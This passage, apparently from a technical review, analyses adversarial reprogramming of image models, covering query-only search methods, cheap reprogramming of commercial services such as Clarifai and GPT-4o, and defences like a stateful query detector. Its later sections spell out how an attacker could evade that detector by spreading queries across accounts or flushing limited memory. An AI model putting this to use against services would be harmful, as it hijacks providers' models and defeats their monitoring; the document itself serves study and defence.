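For the MLP, allowing every mapping but no rotations reduced the error by 4 points, and allowing rotations but only threshold mappings reduced it by 8. Allowing every mapping and rotations together reduced it by 43. When either the mappings or the rotations were restricted, more training data reduced the error by only about 4 points before it levelled off far above 1 per cent. When neither was restricted, 50 examples were enough in every run to find the rotation that turned the digits upright.

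The third row shows that the best rotation depends on the mapping. If the network recognised every digit correctly, the best threshold mapping would call 0 even and all other digits odd. This is right for six digits out of ten, so the error would be about 40 per cent. The actual error was 36.13 per cent for the MLP and lower for LeNet. In at least some runs, the search must therefore have chosen a rotation that left the digits sideways or upside down, because the network's mistakes on them happened to make a threshold mapping more accurate.

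Ye and colleagues also tried one untrained network of each type, with all four rotations and all 1,024 mappings. After 3,200 examples, the error was 43.55 per cent for the MLP and 50.75 per cent for LeNet, compared with 49.25 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. They describe this as near chance and conclude that a flexible mapping helps only if the source model already separates the relevant inputs. But the MLP did somewhat better than guessing, and one network of each type is a small sample.

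This doesn't contradict Englert and Lazić's success with random networks, because their programs had thousands of adjustable pixels, while here the user could only choose among four rotations. Those rotations also included the exact solution for a trained network, so the experiment demonstrates the two losses clearly but doesn't show how large they are in ordinary reprogramming.

### Finding out which loss is responsible

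To measure the mapping restriction for a given program, the user can run labelled target inputs through the source model and record the predicted source labels. Using half of these inputs, the user maps each source label to the target class it most often accompanies. The error of this mapping on the other half estimates R_all(g). The restriction is the difference between this error and the error of the best allowed mapping, also fitted on the first half and tested on the second.

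The split into halves is necessary because testing the unrestricted mapping on the inputs used to fit it would make R_all(g) look too low. An ImageNet network has 1,000 labels, and if a label occurs only once in the sample, the mapping will always be right about that example.

Information loss is harder to estimate because nobody knows R* for most real tasks. Ye and colleagues could calculate R* for an artificial task with only 16 possible inputs, grouped into eight pairs. Each pair had one input from each of two classes, and a random 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, so R* was 10 per cent.

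In one version of this task, the source model gave both inputs in each of two pairs the same label. In another, all the source labels were distinct, but the mapping had to give the wrong answer for one input in each of two pairs. The lowest possible error was 20 per cent in both versions. From 20,000 examples, Ye and colleagues estimated an information loss of 9.8 points and no mapping restriction in the first version. In the second, they estimated no information loss and a mapping restriction of 10.0 points. The 9.8-point estimate is slightly too low because a mapping fitted to a sample benefits from small chance imbalances between the classes.

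For a real task, one can still bound the information loss. R* can't be negative, so the loss is at most R_all(g). R* also can't exceed the error of a classifier trained directly on the target task, so the loss is at least R_all(g) minus that error. Suppose the current mapping is the best one allowed and has an error of 40 per cent, while the unrestricted mapping has an error of 15 per cent and a direct classifier 3 per cent. The mapping restriction then accounts for 25 percentage points of error, and the information loss for between 12 and 15.

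In this case, a freer mapping would help most. The user could allow several source labels per class, use Bayesian weights, or train a linear layer if the model returns logits. For a network with 1,000 labels, allowing any relabelling is less demanding than it sounds, because only the labels it predicts for target inputs matter.

If information loss is the larger part, the input transformation has to change. The user could enlarge the program, resize the target images, or let the program vary with the input. Ye and colleagues cite a method that uses a small network to generate a different mask for each image. A more flexible transformation usually needs more training data, as their bound on the sample size reflects. If the source model can return logits instead of labels, using the logits may recover some of the lost information without a new program.

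These estimates describe the user's current program, not the best possible one. A large information loss shows that this program makes the model confuse inputs from different classes, but another program with the same mask might let the model distinguish them.

### Whether the program deserves the credit

To measure how much accuracy the program adds beyond the fitted output mapping, the user removes the program, refits the mapping on the same training examples, and measures accuracy on the same held-out inputs. The program's contribution is the original accuracy minus this new accuracy.

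Refitting the mapping is essential when the program is removed to measure its effect. The original mapping suits the outputs that the model produces with the program, just as Chen and colleagues' frequency-based mapping suited the outputs without one. If the user kept the old mapping, accuracy might fall simply because the mapping no longer matched the outputs, and the user would overestimate the program's effect.

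When all mappings were allowed, rotating the digits raised the MLP's accuracy from 60.2 to 99.0 per cent, a gain of about 39 points. With threshold mappings, rotation added only 8 points. The measured benefit of a program therefore depends on which mappings are allowed, so the runs with and without the program should allow the same set.

For ordinary programs, the credit varies between tasks, as it did between CIFAR-10 and house numbers in the experiments by Li, Ansari and colleagues.

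Chen and colleagues' linear probes allow a similar comparison, since they also fit an output layer without a program. These are the accuracies in per cent for a program with iterative remapping and, after each slash, for a linear probe:

| Target dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 75.2 / 65.0 | 75.8 / 63.5 | 81.4 / 51.0 |
| ABIDE, brain connectivity | 76.9 / 65.4 | 63.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 54.8 |
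| CIFAR-10 | 65.5 / 85.9 | 76.6 / 90.1 | 81.7 / 94.1 |
| Flowers102 | 27.9 / 88.0 | 24.6 / 90.9 | 27.9 / 89.1 |

On SVHN and ABIDE, the program did better than the linear probe with all three source models, even though its mapping used only one source label per class. This suggests that the program made the networks compute something that their features didn't already provide in a linear form. On the other eleven datasets, the linear probe did better with every network.

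The linear probe also had a much freer output layer, so that result doesn't show that the program was useless. Its target images may also have been larger, without a frame around them. A fairer test would compare iterative remapping with and without the program.

With CLIP, the user can omit the output mapping. In their study of query-only methods, Zhang and colleagues also used exact gradients to train programs for CLIP on ten datasets, with 16 labelled images per class. Average accuracy rose from 57.2 per cent without a program to 74.4 per cent with one. Accuracy rose by 43 points on a set of satellite images but fell from 85.9 to 81.6 per cent on photographs of food.

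Neither result involved a fitted mapping, so the program caused the whole change. But the comparison doesn't show that the program was necessary, because a mapping fitted to CLIP's outputs on the same 16 images per class might have achieved some of the gain without it.

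## When the search misses a program that exists

If reprogramming accuracy is low, there may be no good program for the task, or there may be one that the optimiser didn't find. The approximation error is only the error of the best available program. A search that stops at a worse program adds further error, which more training data won't necessarily remove.

A failed search doesn't show that no good program exists. Ruling one out requires a proof, like Englert and Lazić's for some two-layer networks, or an exhaustive search, like Ye and colleagues' test of all four rotations.

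### Signs of a failed search

A training loss that stays high rules out overfitting as the main problem, but it doesn't show whether the search missed a better program or none existed. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues' program for Inception V3 correctly classified 73.1 per cent of the training images and 69.1 per cent of the test images, so overfitting accounts for only a few points of the error. The search made about 1,800 passes through the training images, so it probably didn't stop too early, but it may have settled on a poor program when a better one existed.

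Restarting the search from different initial programs can help show whether a good program exists. If one run succeeds and the others fail on the same network, a good program exists and the failed runs missed it. Englert and Lazić's uneven results for EfficientNet-B0 don't show this, because each run also gave the network new random weights. If every run stops at about the same loss, a better program is less likely to exist, although all the runs may have got stuck for the same reason.

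The clearest sign that a search without exact gradients has missed a program is that a search with them finds one for the same model and task. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang and colleagues reprogrammed a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to read the house numbers in SVHN. With gradients, they reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. Two methods that used only the model's outputs reached about 30 per cent, even though a much more accurate program existed.

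The result is harder to interpret when a search with exact gradients also fails. In classifying food photographs, even a program trained with exact gradients lowered CLIP's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing the input may be inherently unsuitable for such tasks, but the program may also have overfitted, because it had only 16 training images per class.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

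*Zeroth-order optimisation* estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when the user changes the program slightly. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, applied it to reprogramming and called the result black-box adversarial reprogramming, or BAR. Let W be the program's d adjustable numbers and f(W) the loss. For a random direction U_j of length 1 and a small step β, the estimate is

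g_j = d · [(f(W + βU_j) − f(W)) / β] · U_j

The fraction approximates the slope of the loss in the direction U_j. BAR averages the estimates from q random directions and uses the average in place of the gradient.

For example, suppose a program has two adjustable numbers and the true gradient is (3, 4). The direction (1, 0) has a slope of 3, which gives the estimate 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). The direction (0, 1) gives (0, 8), and the average of the two is (3, 4). Random directions are rarely perpendicular like these, so their average approaches the true gradient only over many samples.

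With q directions, each training image takes q + 1 queries per step, one for the current program and one for each direction. A step with 25 directions and 20 images therefore takes 520 queries. Changing each of the program's d numbers separately is accurate but takes d + 1 queries, as *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) points out. A frame around a 200-by-200-pixel image in a 224-by-224-pixel input has 30,528 numbers, so each step would take more than 30,000 queries per image.

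Using fewer directions makes the estimate noisy. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that the variance of an estimate from one direction is

(d − 1)‖∇f‖²

even if the slope is measured perfectly. Averaging q independent directions divides this by q. For the frame with 30,528 numbers and 55 directions, the noise is typically about 24 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 88 degrees away from it.

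The search can still make progress because the noise partly cancels over many steps while the small correct parts add up. But it has to take smaller steps, so it needs more of them. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) reports that the number of queries grows linearly with d for standard methods of this kind.

A larger program can therefore be worse for a query-only search, even though it may contain better solutions. With exact gradients, enlarging the frame raised accuracy in all of Zheng and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues compared three query-only methods on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. The method with 69,000 adjustable numbers reached 70.9 per cent accuracy, while those with 37,000 and 9,000 reached 77.3 and 73.3 per cent. The methods differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about size. Varying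 only some of the numbers at a time can also reduce the noise, but *Position* (2026) warns that any extra queries needed to choose them count against the saving.

### Medical images in 2020

Tsai and colleagues tested BAR on ImageNet classifiers with three medical tasks. They classified brain-connectivity graphs by whether the person had autism, retina photographs by the severity of diabetic eye disease, and photographs of skin lesions by type. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, in per cent:

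| Target task | Classes | Directions (q) | Queries only | Exact gradients | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 2 | 25 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 55 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 65 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 76.9 |

Across these and two other networks, searching with queries alone found programs that scored within 0.3 to 2.9 points of those found using exact gradients.

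The query-only search had low accuracy with 15 directions, and accuracy rose with more directions before levelling off. Tsai and colleagues used the *focal loss*, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. It raised BAR's accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared to cross-entropy, but sometimes made only a marginal difference with exact gradients. The possible programs were the same with either loss, so the gain suggests that the query-only search had missed better ones when it used cross-entropy.

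They also reprogrammed commercial services, including Clarifai's content-moderation service, which sorts images into categories such as "gore", "drugs" and "safe". With 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04, the reprogrammed service classified 67.3 per cent of the autism test graphs correctly. With 26,400 queries, which cost $31.68, it reached 72.8 per cent on diabetic eye disease.

A traffic-sign classifier built with Microsoft's Custom Vision service scored 48.2 per cent on the autism task with one direction, 62.3 with five and 67.8 with ten. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 69.15.) The ten-direction search cost $20.46 for 10,230 queries, exactly 11 for each of the 930 training graphs, so it seems to have gone through them only once. The test set had 104 graphs, so an accuracy near 67 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. The improvement from one direction to ten is probably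 real, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Query-only search on newer models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found much larger gaps between searching with queries and searching with gradients. With the vision transformer trained on ImageNet, BAR averaged 20.4 per cent accuracy over ten datasets, compared to 56.8 per cent with exact gradients. BlackVIP, which trains a small network to produce a different pattern for each image, reached at most 34.8 per cent. BAR needed 1.7 billion calls to the model, and BlackVIP needed 2.6 billion. Many of these datasets have far more classes than Tsai and colleagues' medical tasks, which may partly explain the larger gap.

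Besides the noise and the cost of training, Zhang and colleagues object that the user must keep paying for a call for every new input. They also argue that some newer models respond too little to the changes the search relies on.

Their alternative, AReS, moves the search to a model on the user's own computer:

1. The user sends each training image to the service once, without a program, and records the probabilities it returns.
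2. The user adds one linear layer to a frozen local image model and trains the layer to reproduce these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this *priming*. If the service is an ImageNet classifier, the layer learns to give ImageNet labels, even when the target task is to recognise flowers.
3. The user learns a program for the local model with exact gradients and from then on uses only this model.

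They tested it on EuroSAT with 16 training images per class. The services were LLaVA, an open-source model that answers questions about images, OpenAI's GPT-4o and an image classifier from Clarifai. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the cost of training and testing in brackets:

| Method | LLaVA | GPT-4o | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 40.1 | 59.4 ($14.60) | – |
| BAR | 34.1 | 59.1 ($72.20) | 68.1 ($48.10) |
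| BlackVIP | 39.4 | 60.1 ($101.00) | 72.1 ($67.30) |
| AReS | 73.1 | 87.2 ($0.30) | 83.2 ($0.20) |
| Program from exact gradients | 91.3 | – | – |

For LLaVA, the result with gradients shows that a good program exists and that both query-only searches missed it. For GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI can compute gradients, so the search could have failed because no good program exists or because it missed one. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o is robust to the patterns. In their example, the model saw a flower photograph with a learned pattern and mentioned the visual alteration, but still described the flower correctly. This suggests that it can ignore that pattern, but doesn't rule out that another would work.

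The search may also have been harder because the scores were confidences between 0 and 1 that LLaVA and GPT-4o were asked to write down for each class. If a model tends to write round numbers, a small change to the program often won't change the scores, and the estimated gradient is then zero.

The success of AReS doesn't show whether GPT-4o can be reprogrammed, because the program AReS learns runs on the local model. On EuroSAT, the local model reached 80.1 per cent without any service, using a program and a trained linear layer but no priming, compared with 85.7 per cent for AReS. Both scores were higher than the 73.3 per cent BlackVIP reached with CLIP as the service.

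Priming made a bigger difference across all ten datasets. With CLIP as the service, it raised the reprogrammed local model's average accuracy from 38.2 to 65.4 per cent. BAR averaged 61.4 per cent and BlackVIP 62.9, and each needed more than 600 million calls and 185 hours of training, compared with about 17,000 calls and 3.7 hours for AReS. Reprogramming CLIP itself with exact gradients still did much better, averaging 74.4 per cent.

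AReS can't do better than the local model allows. On food photographs it scored 68.8 per cent, while CLIP without a program scored 85.9. On car models AReS scored 43.2 per cent and CLIP 65.2. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking after priming whether the local model is good enough, and using the service without a program if it isn't. This raised the average to 69.3 per cent.

### Defences that try to make the search fail

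A provider can defend a model by ensuring that no good program exists or by making one too hard to find. Adversarial training did neither for Inception V3, which, when reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits, was 97.52 per cent accurate with the training and 97.53 per cent without it. The likely reasons Elsayed and colleagues give are the size of the program, the unfamiliar images, and the fact that a program repurposes the network instead of causing a particular mistake. MNIST is an easy task, though, so the test could have missed a loss of accuracy that would appear on harder ones.

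*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), which describes a different attack on classifiers, states in passing that reprogramming is disrupted by input sanitisation, which means altering inputs before the model receives them, for example by cropping or blurring. If an attacker learned a frame on a model without cropping, adding cropping later would remove part of the frame. But if the service always sanitises its inputs, a query-only search measures the model's outputs for sanitised inputs, so it may find a program that survives sanitisation.

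*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) instead tests a defence that tries to detect the attacker's search. To estimate a gradient, an attacker sends many nearly identical pictures. The detector stores each user's queries and uses a small network to turn every picture into 256 numbers, so it can measure how similar two pictures are. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same user. If their average distance from the new query is below a threshold, it flags an attack and the service blocks the account.

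The study measures success as a share of the possible detections. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, and it starts again after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51. An attacker can also learn a program on another network with exact gradients and then improve it with a few queries to the target. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, where AlexNet was the other network:

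| Target task | Start of the search | Queries | Accuracy, per cent | Detections | Share of possible detections, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | Random program | 134,400 | 78.2 | 2,237 | 84.9 |
| Eye disease | Program from AlexNet | 26,400 | 82.2 | 461 | 89.1 |
| Eye disease | Program from AlexNet | 14,400 | 77.6 | 193 | 68.4 |
| Skin lesions | Random program | 51,480 | 79.1 | 973 | 96.4 |
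| Skin lesions | Program from AlexNet | 8,580 | 80.4 | 144 | 85.6 |

Even at a share of 68.4 per cent, an account lasts only about 75 queries on average. Starting from AlexNet's program helps the attacker mainly by reducing the number of queries. For eye disease, it reduced the number of blocked accounts from 2,237 to 193 with almost the same accuracy. With 26,400 queries, accuracy exceeded the 79.4 per cent that exact gradients had reached on ResNet-50, so the exact-gradient search had also missed a better program.

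The study may understate how many accounts an attacker needs. It describes ten passes through 3,000 training images for eye disease. With 55 directions, each image takes 56 queries per pass, so training would take 1.68 million queries. The study reports only 134,400, which is exactly 56 for each of the 2,400 test images.

The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If one flag is enough to block an account, an honest user would be blocked after about 1,000 queries on average. Users who send similar pictures, such as frames from a video, might be blocked much sooner.

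The study didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. An attacker who sends at most 50 queries from each account is never flagged and would need 2,688 accounts for the longest search in the table. The defence therefore depends on how much each new account costs. The tests also assumed that the detector had unlimited memory. If its memory were limited, an attacker could send unrelated pictures until the detector had discarded the earlier queries.

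AReS avoids the repeated queries by sending each training image only once, without a program. A service could make priming less useful by returning less information. On EuroSAT, AReS's accuracy fell from 85.7 to 70.7 per cent when the service returned only its top label, without scores. That is about the accuracy of reprogramming the local model without priming. But honest users would lose the scores too, and Neekhara and colleagues' text programs worked fairly well with predicted labels alone.

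## Telling reprogramming from overfitting

Accuracy on held-out inputs is a direct test for overfitting, but it doesn't show where the accuracy comes from. It may come from what the source model learned, from the parts trained around that model, or from a task so easy that almost any method succeeds. Telling these apart requires control experiments, and researchers have run only some of them.

### Training and test accuracy in 2018

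Elsayed and colleagues measured accuracy on both training and test images for two of their tasks. These are the results in per cent, with training accuracy before each slash:

| Source model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.8 / 97.5 | 73.1 / 69.1 |
| Inception V4 | 96.4 / 96.5 | 69.5 / 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.7 / 97.4 | 69.9 / 67.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 94.8 / 95.3 | 64.1 / 62.1 |
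| ResNet V2 101 | 96.5 / 96.6 | 64.4 / 63.0 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.1 / 95.0 | 60.0 / 58.6 |

On MNIST, accuracy was at most 0.3 points lower on test images than on training images, and three networks did slightly better on the test images. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 97.5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so the gap for Inception V3 could be chance. The gaps on CIFAR-10 are between 1.3 and 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the CIFAR-10 programs overfitted a little.

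Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming doesn't work purely by memorising the training images and that the programs aren't brittle to small changes in the input. The first conclusion is sound, because a program that had only memorised its training digits would get about 10 per cent of new ones right. The second is less secure because the test digits come from the same collection as the training digits, and accuracy on them doesn't show whether a program still works when a digit is blurred or moved by a few pixels.

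The small gaps are notable because the frame has about 266,000 adjustable numbers, more than four for every training digit. The penalty on large entries may have helped prevent overfitting, but Elsayed and colleagues report no runs without it.

The gap between training and test accuracy also limits the estimation error. Suppose the search finds the program and mapping with the fewest mistakes on the training sample. The best program overall makes at least as many mistakes on that sample, and its error rate, averaged over many such samples, equals its error rate on new inputs. So the average estimation error can't exceed the average gap. If the search finds a program that makes more training mistakes than necessary, the excess has to be added to this limit. For Inception V3 on MNIST, more training digits would probably have raised test accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point at most,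 unless the search had missed a better program.

A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't by itself mean that reprogramming worked, because a program that makes the network output "tench" every time scores about 10 per cent on both sets.

Test accuracy alone can also leave a failure unexplained. Zheng and colleagues report only test accuracy, which was 21.8 per cent on MNIST for an AlexNet trained on Chinese digits. They attribute the failure to badly aligned gradients. But the program had 148,176 parameters and was trained on only 5,000 images, about 30 parameters per image, with no penalty on large values. If training accuracy was also near 20 per cent, overfitting was not the main problem, but a figure near 100 per cent would mean that the program had memorised the images.

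### How many examples a program needs

Ye and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error for source models that return only a label. It uses two counts:

- C_g(m) is the largest number of different lists of source labels that the available programs can produce on m target inputs.
- C_h(m) is the largest number of different lists of target labels that the allowed output mappings can make from one of those lists.

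With n training examples, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

η + 4√6 · √((log C_g(2n) + log C_h(2n) + log(1/δ)) / n)

where the logarithms are natural and η is the amount by which the search misses the lowest possible training error. The logarithms add up because the counts multiply. If the programs can produce 100 lists of source labels and the mappings can relabel each in 8 ways, the whole pipeline can give at most 800 different lists of answers. The fewer lists it can give, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training labels by luck.

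The second count depends on how many source labels the programs can make the model output. Suppose the target task has ten classes, the source model has 1,000 labels, and the user allows every mapping from source labels to target classes. Then log C_h is about 2,300 if the target inputs can receive all 1,000 labels, but about 69 if no program can make the model output more than 30. Reprogramming a model with many labels therefore doesn't necessarily require more target examples than reprogramming one with few.

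To check the effect of these counts, Ye and colleagues returned to their artificial task with 16 inputs in eight pairs, where 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. In one version, the program could swap the two inputs of a pair before they reached the source model, and it could do so independently for r of the eight pairs. In the other version, the program did nothing and the output mapping could swap the two answers instead. Either way there were 2^r possible classifiers, including the best one, so the approximation error was zero. The table gives the average estimation error over 200 runs, in percentage points:

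| Pairs that can be swapped (r) | 8 examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.95 | 4.55 | 1.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 6 | 13.40 | 7.05 | 2.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | 17.65 | 9.90 | 2.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each pair the search gets the wrong way round adds 10 points to the error. With eight examples and eight swappable pairs, it therefore got nearly two pairs wrong on average. At that sample size, a pair appears only about once on average, and some don't appear at all.

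The two versions gave identical errors in every case. Ye and colleagues expected this from the theorem, but it would have happened regardless. Both versions contain the same classifiers, and the search tried all of them and broke ties by the same rule, so it had to choose the same classifier for both. Error also rose with r and fell with more examples, which is better evidence for the theorem.

### Why the bound is empty for a full-size program

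The bound is much larger than these errors. For r = 8, 512 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.27, but the measured estimation error was zero and no error rate can exceed 1.

For a program of normal size, such as Zheng and colleagues' frame of 148,176 numbers, the discrepancy is enormous. According to the formula for linear classifiers given earlier, a program of p numbers and a source model with K labels satisfy

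log C_g(m) ≤ p · log(1 + mK(K − 1))

With 60,000 training examples, m is 120,000. If the model has 1,000 labels, the right-hand side is about 3.8 million. Dividing this by 60,000, taking the square root and multiplying by 4√6 gives an upper bound of about 78 on the estimation error. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 490 million training examples. To get the same bound with the original 60,000, the program could have at most 24 adjustable numbers, or eight pixels in three colours.

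A sharper version of the formula, also from Ye and colleagues, gives about 59. For a program this large, both versions are worse than assuming nothing about the program. There are only 1,000^120,000 ways to assign one of 1,000 labels to each of 120,000 inputs, and using that number for C_g gives about 36. The formula for ReLU networks adds a term for each hidden layer, so it gives a larger value than the formula for linear models.

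Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any number of independent yes-or-no choices in the program and the mapping together, they construct tasks on which every learning method has an average estimation error of at least about

0.049 · √(number of choices / n)

as long as there are no more choices than examples. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow in the same way, but their constants are far apart. With 100 choices and 10,000 examples, the lower bound is half a percentage point and the upper bound 83.

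An upper bound of 78 doesn't predict that the program will overfit, because the theorem has to hold for the hardest possible task and for every program the user could have chosen. Classifying digits is much easier than the hardest task, and gradient descent from a particular starting point probably reaches only a small fraction of the possible programs. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows. In the worst case, doubling the number of adjustable numbers roughly doubles the examples needed, and halving the estimation error takes about four times as many. Testing a particular program on held-out inputs shows whether it has overfitted.

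### Random labels

The user can measure a program's capacity to memorise, instead of bounding it, by shuffling the training labels so that they have nothing to do with the images, then learning a program and mapping in the same way as before. Any training accuracy above chance is then due to memorisation.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large image networks, trained in the ordinary way, could learn completely random labels for the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly. The same kinds of network generalised well when they learned the real labels. High training accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the task, but a network that can memorise random labels may still learn a real pattern when there is one.

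The rotated digits from Ye and colleagues' other experiment show how such a test would work for reprogramming. The search chose among four rotations and 1,024 output mappings, so it had at most 4,096 classifiers. If the labels were coin tosses, the best of N classifiers would have an average training accuracy of at most

1/2 + √(log N / 2n)

This is about 79 per cent with 50 examples and 54 per cent with 3,200. With the real labels and only 50 examples, the search found a classifier that labelled about 99 per cent of new images correctly, which is too many to be luck.

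Nobody can list all the classifiers a pixel program could produce, so the user would have to run the search on shuffled labels. If a frame trained on shuffled MNIST labels fits them no better than chance, the 97.8 per cent accuracy on the real training labels must reflect regularities in the digits. If it fits them well, the training accuracy would be worthless as evidence, but the test accuracy would still count. A low score on shuffled labels can also mean that the search failed, since random labels may be harder for gradient descent to fit than real ones. The score therefore depends on both the program and the search.

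### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels can't reveal memorisation that also works on the test set, which can happen when parts of the training inputs, such as words, recur in the test inputs. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this problem in 2019 for *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal features to find out what those features contain. A probe might predict parts of speech accurately because the features encode them, or because it has learned which words are usually nouns.

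Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. If "cat" has label 7 in the training sentences, it has label 7 in the test sentences too. The labels carry no linguistic information, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 30 on the control task has a selectivity of 67 points. If it scores 95 on the control task, its selectivity is 2, and its 97 per cent is little evidence about the features. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the language model ELMo were not selective.

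A control task would suit the text experiments by Neekhara and colleagues, because their learned table has tens of millions of entries and replaces one token at a time. The task could give each word in the target vocabulary a random value and label each text by the sum of its words' values. High accuracy would mean that the table can store arbitrary facts about words, and so could do much of the real task without the source model.

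The counting task in the 2018 experiments also needs a control task, because its test images were almost certainly not new. Each image has between one and ten identical squares on a grid of 16 places, so there are only 58,650 possible images. Elsayed and colleagues tested each program on 100,000 sampled images, which must include repeats. For Inception V3, the optimiser processed 20 million images during training. If those were sampled in the same way, each possible image appeared hundreds of times, and the accuracy of 99.93 per cent on this task is a training accuracy.

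It still seems unlikely that a frame of pixels memorised 58,650 answers, but its size doesn't rule this out. Storing one of ten answers for each image takes about 195,000 bits, and the frame has about 264,000 adjustable numbers. One could test this by giving every arrangement of squares a random label from one to ten and learning a new program. If accuracy stayed near 10 per cent, the original program must have used the number of squares.

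Such repeats are much rarer among photographs and handwritten digits. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found in 2020 that about 3.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A control task of this kind therefore contains few repeats to exploit, and shuffled labels and a held-out set are usually enough to tell reprogramming from overfitting.

### A source model with random weights

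A source model with random weights, the control in the earlier experiments on untrained networks, shows how much accuracy is possible without training on the source task.

In 2021, Zexuan Zhong, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen used a randomly initialised model as a control for learned prompts that make a language model complete facts, such as a person's native language. A correct completion might come from facts stored in the model, but the prompt can also learn to favour "French" if most people in the training examples speak it. A randomly initialised model contains no learned facts, so its correct completions must come from the examples used to learn the prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that the training data did contain such regularities and that prompt-learning methods could exploit them.

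The result is harder to interpret in image reprogramming, because a random network can still compute useful functions of its input. The random networks that reached around 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST were tested on held-out digits, so their accuracy wasn't due to overfitting.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the random network may not respond to its input. Zheng and colleagues' random EfficientNet classified 11.8 per cent of the MNIST digits correctly both before and after they learned a program. On Chinese digits, it scored 9.0 per cent both times. If the program can't influence the network, the score doesn't show how much the program could achieve by memorising. Before relying on this control, the user should check that the random network's outputs change when the input does.

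### A simple classifier on the raw inputs

In the last control, the user trains a simple classifier, such as a linear one, directly on the target inputs, without the source model. If this classifier does as well as the reprogrammed network, the network's accuracy isn't evidence that the source model contributed anything sophisticated.

In 1998, LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner reported that a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters reached 88 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test digits. Zheng and colleagues say that reprogramming works remarkably well when accuracy is at least 90 per cent, and their two ImageNet networks reached 90.1 and 90.6 per cent on MNIST. They used 1,000 test images, so each of their two figures has a standard error of nearly one percentage point. The programs were trained on only 5,000 digits and the linear classifier on 60,000, which counts in the programs' favour.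 Even so, the 90 per cent threshold is only two points above the linear classifier's accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues got 97.5 per cent from Inception V3, which is well above both.

On the counting task, a linear classifier can be perfect. The total brightness of the image reveals the number of squares s, and a linear classifier can give the answer k the score

k·s − k²/2

which is highest when k equals s. With three squares, for instance, the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 4.5 and 4. The reprogrammed network may therefore do nothing more than add up brightness and convert the total into ten labels. It still takes a program to make an ImageNet network do this, but the task doesn't show how complex a computation reprogramming can produce.

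A linear classifier control measures the difficulty of the task, but doesn't show that the program has overfitted or that the source model contributed nothing. A fixed frame doesn't take the digit as input, so it can't act as a linear classifier by itself. The source model or a fitted output mapping must distinguish a 3 from an 8. There is more reason to suspect that the learned parts solve the task alone when they vary with the input or contain a trained layer.

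### Smaller programs

If estimation error is the problem, a program with fewer adjustable numbers should help, unless it raises the approximation error by more than it lowers the estimation error. *LoR-VP* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns two thin matrices for each colour channel, one 224 by 4 and the other 4 by 224. Their product is a pattern of 224 by 224 pixels, which the user adds to the enlarged target image. The pattern covers the whole picture but has only 5,376 adjustable numbers across the three channels, compared with 150,528 if every pixel were free. But its rank in each channel can be at most 4, so every row is a mixture of the same four rows.

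On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this program reached 88.6 per cent accuracy. AutoVP, a method that chooses the size of a learned frame automatically, reached 87.6 with about 101,000 numbers in its program, and iterative remapping with a frame of about 147,000 reached 66.4. The comparison isn't fair to the frames, though, because the three methods read the outputs differently. Jin and colleagues therefore also combined their program with other output mappings. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, in per cent:

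| Output mapping | No program | Frame | Low-rank program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based, fixed before training | 40.8 | – | 57.5 |
| Iterative remapping | – | 14.1 | 62.2 |
| Trained layer on the logits | – | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| New final layer for the network | 65.2 | – | 68.3 |

The low-rank program did better than a frame with the same kind of mapping. The frame may have lost much of its accuracy because it shrinks the target image, while the low-rank pattern lies on top of a full-size one. With a fixed one-to-one mapping and no program at all, the network scored 40.8 per cent, far more than the 14.1 per cent it reached with a frame and iterative remapping. Avoiding overfitting is therefore probably not the main reason the low-rank program did better.

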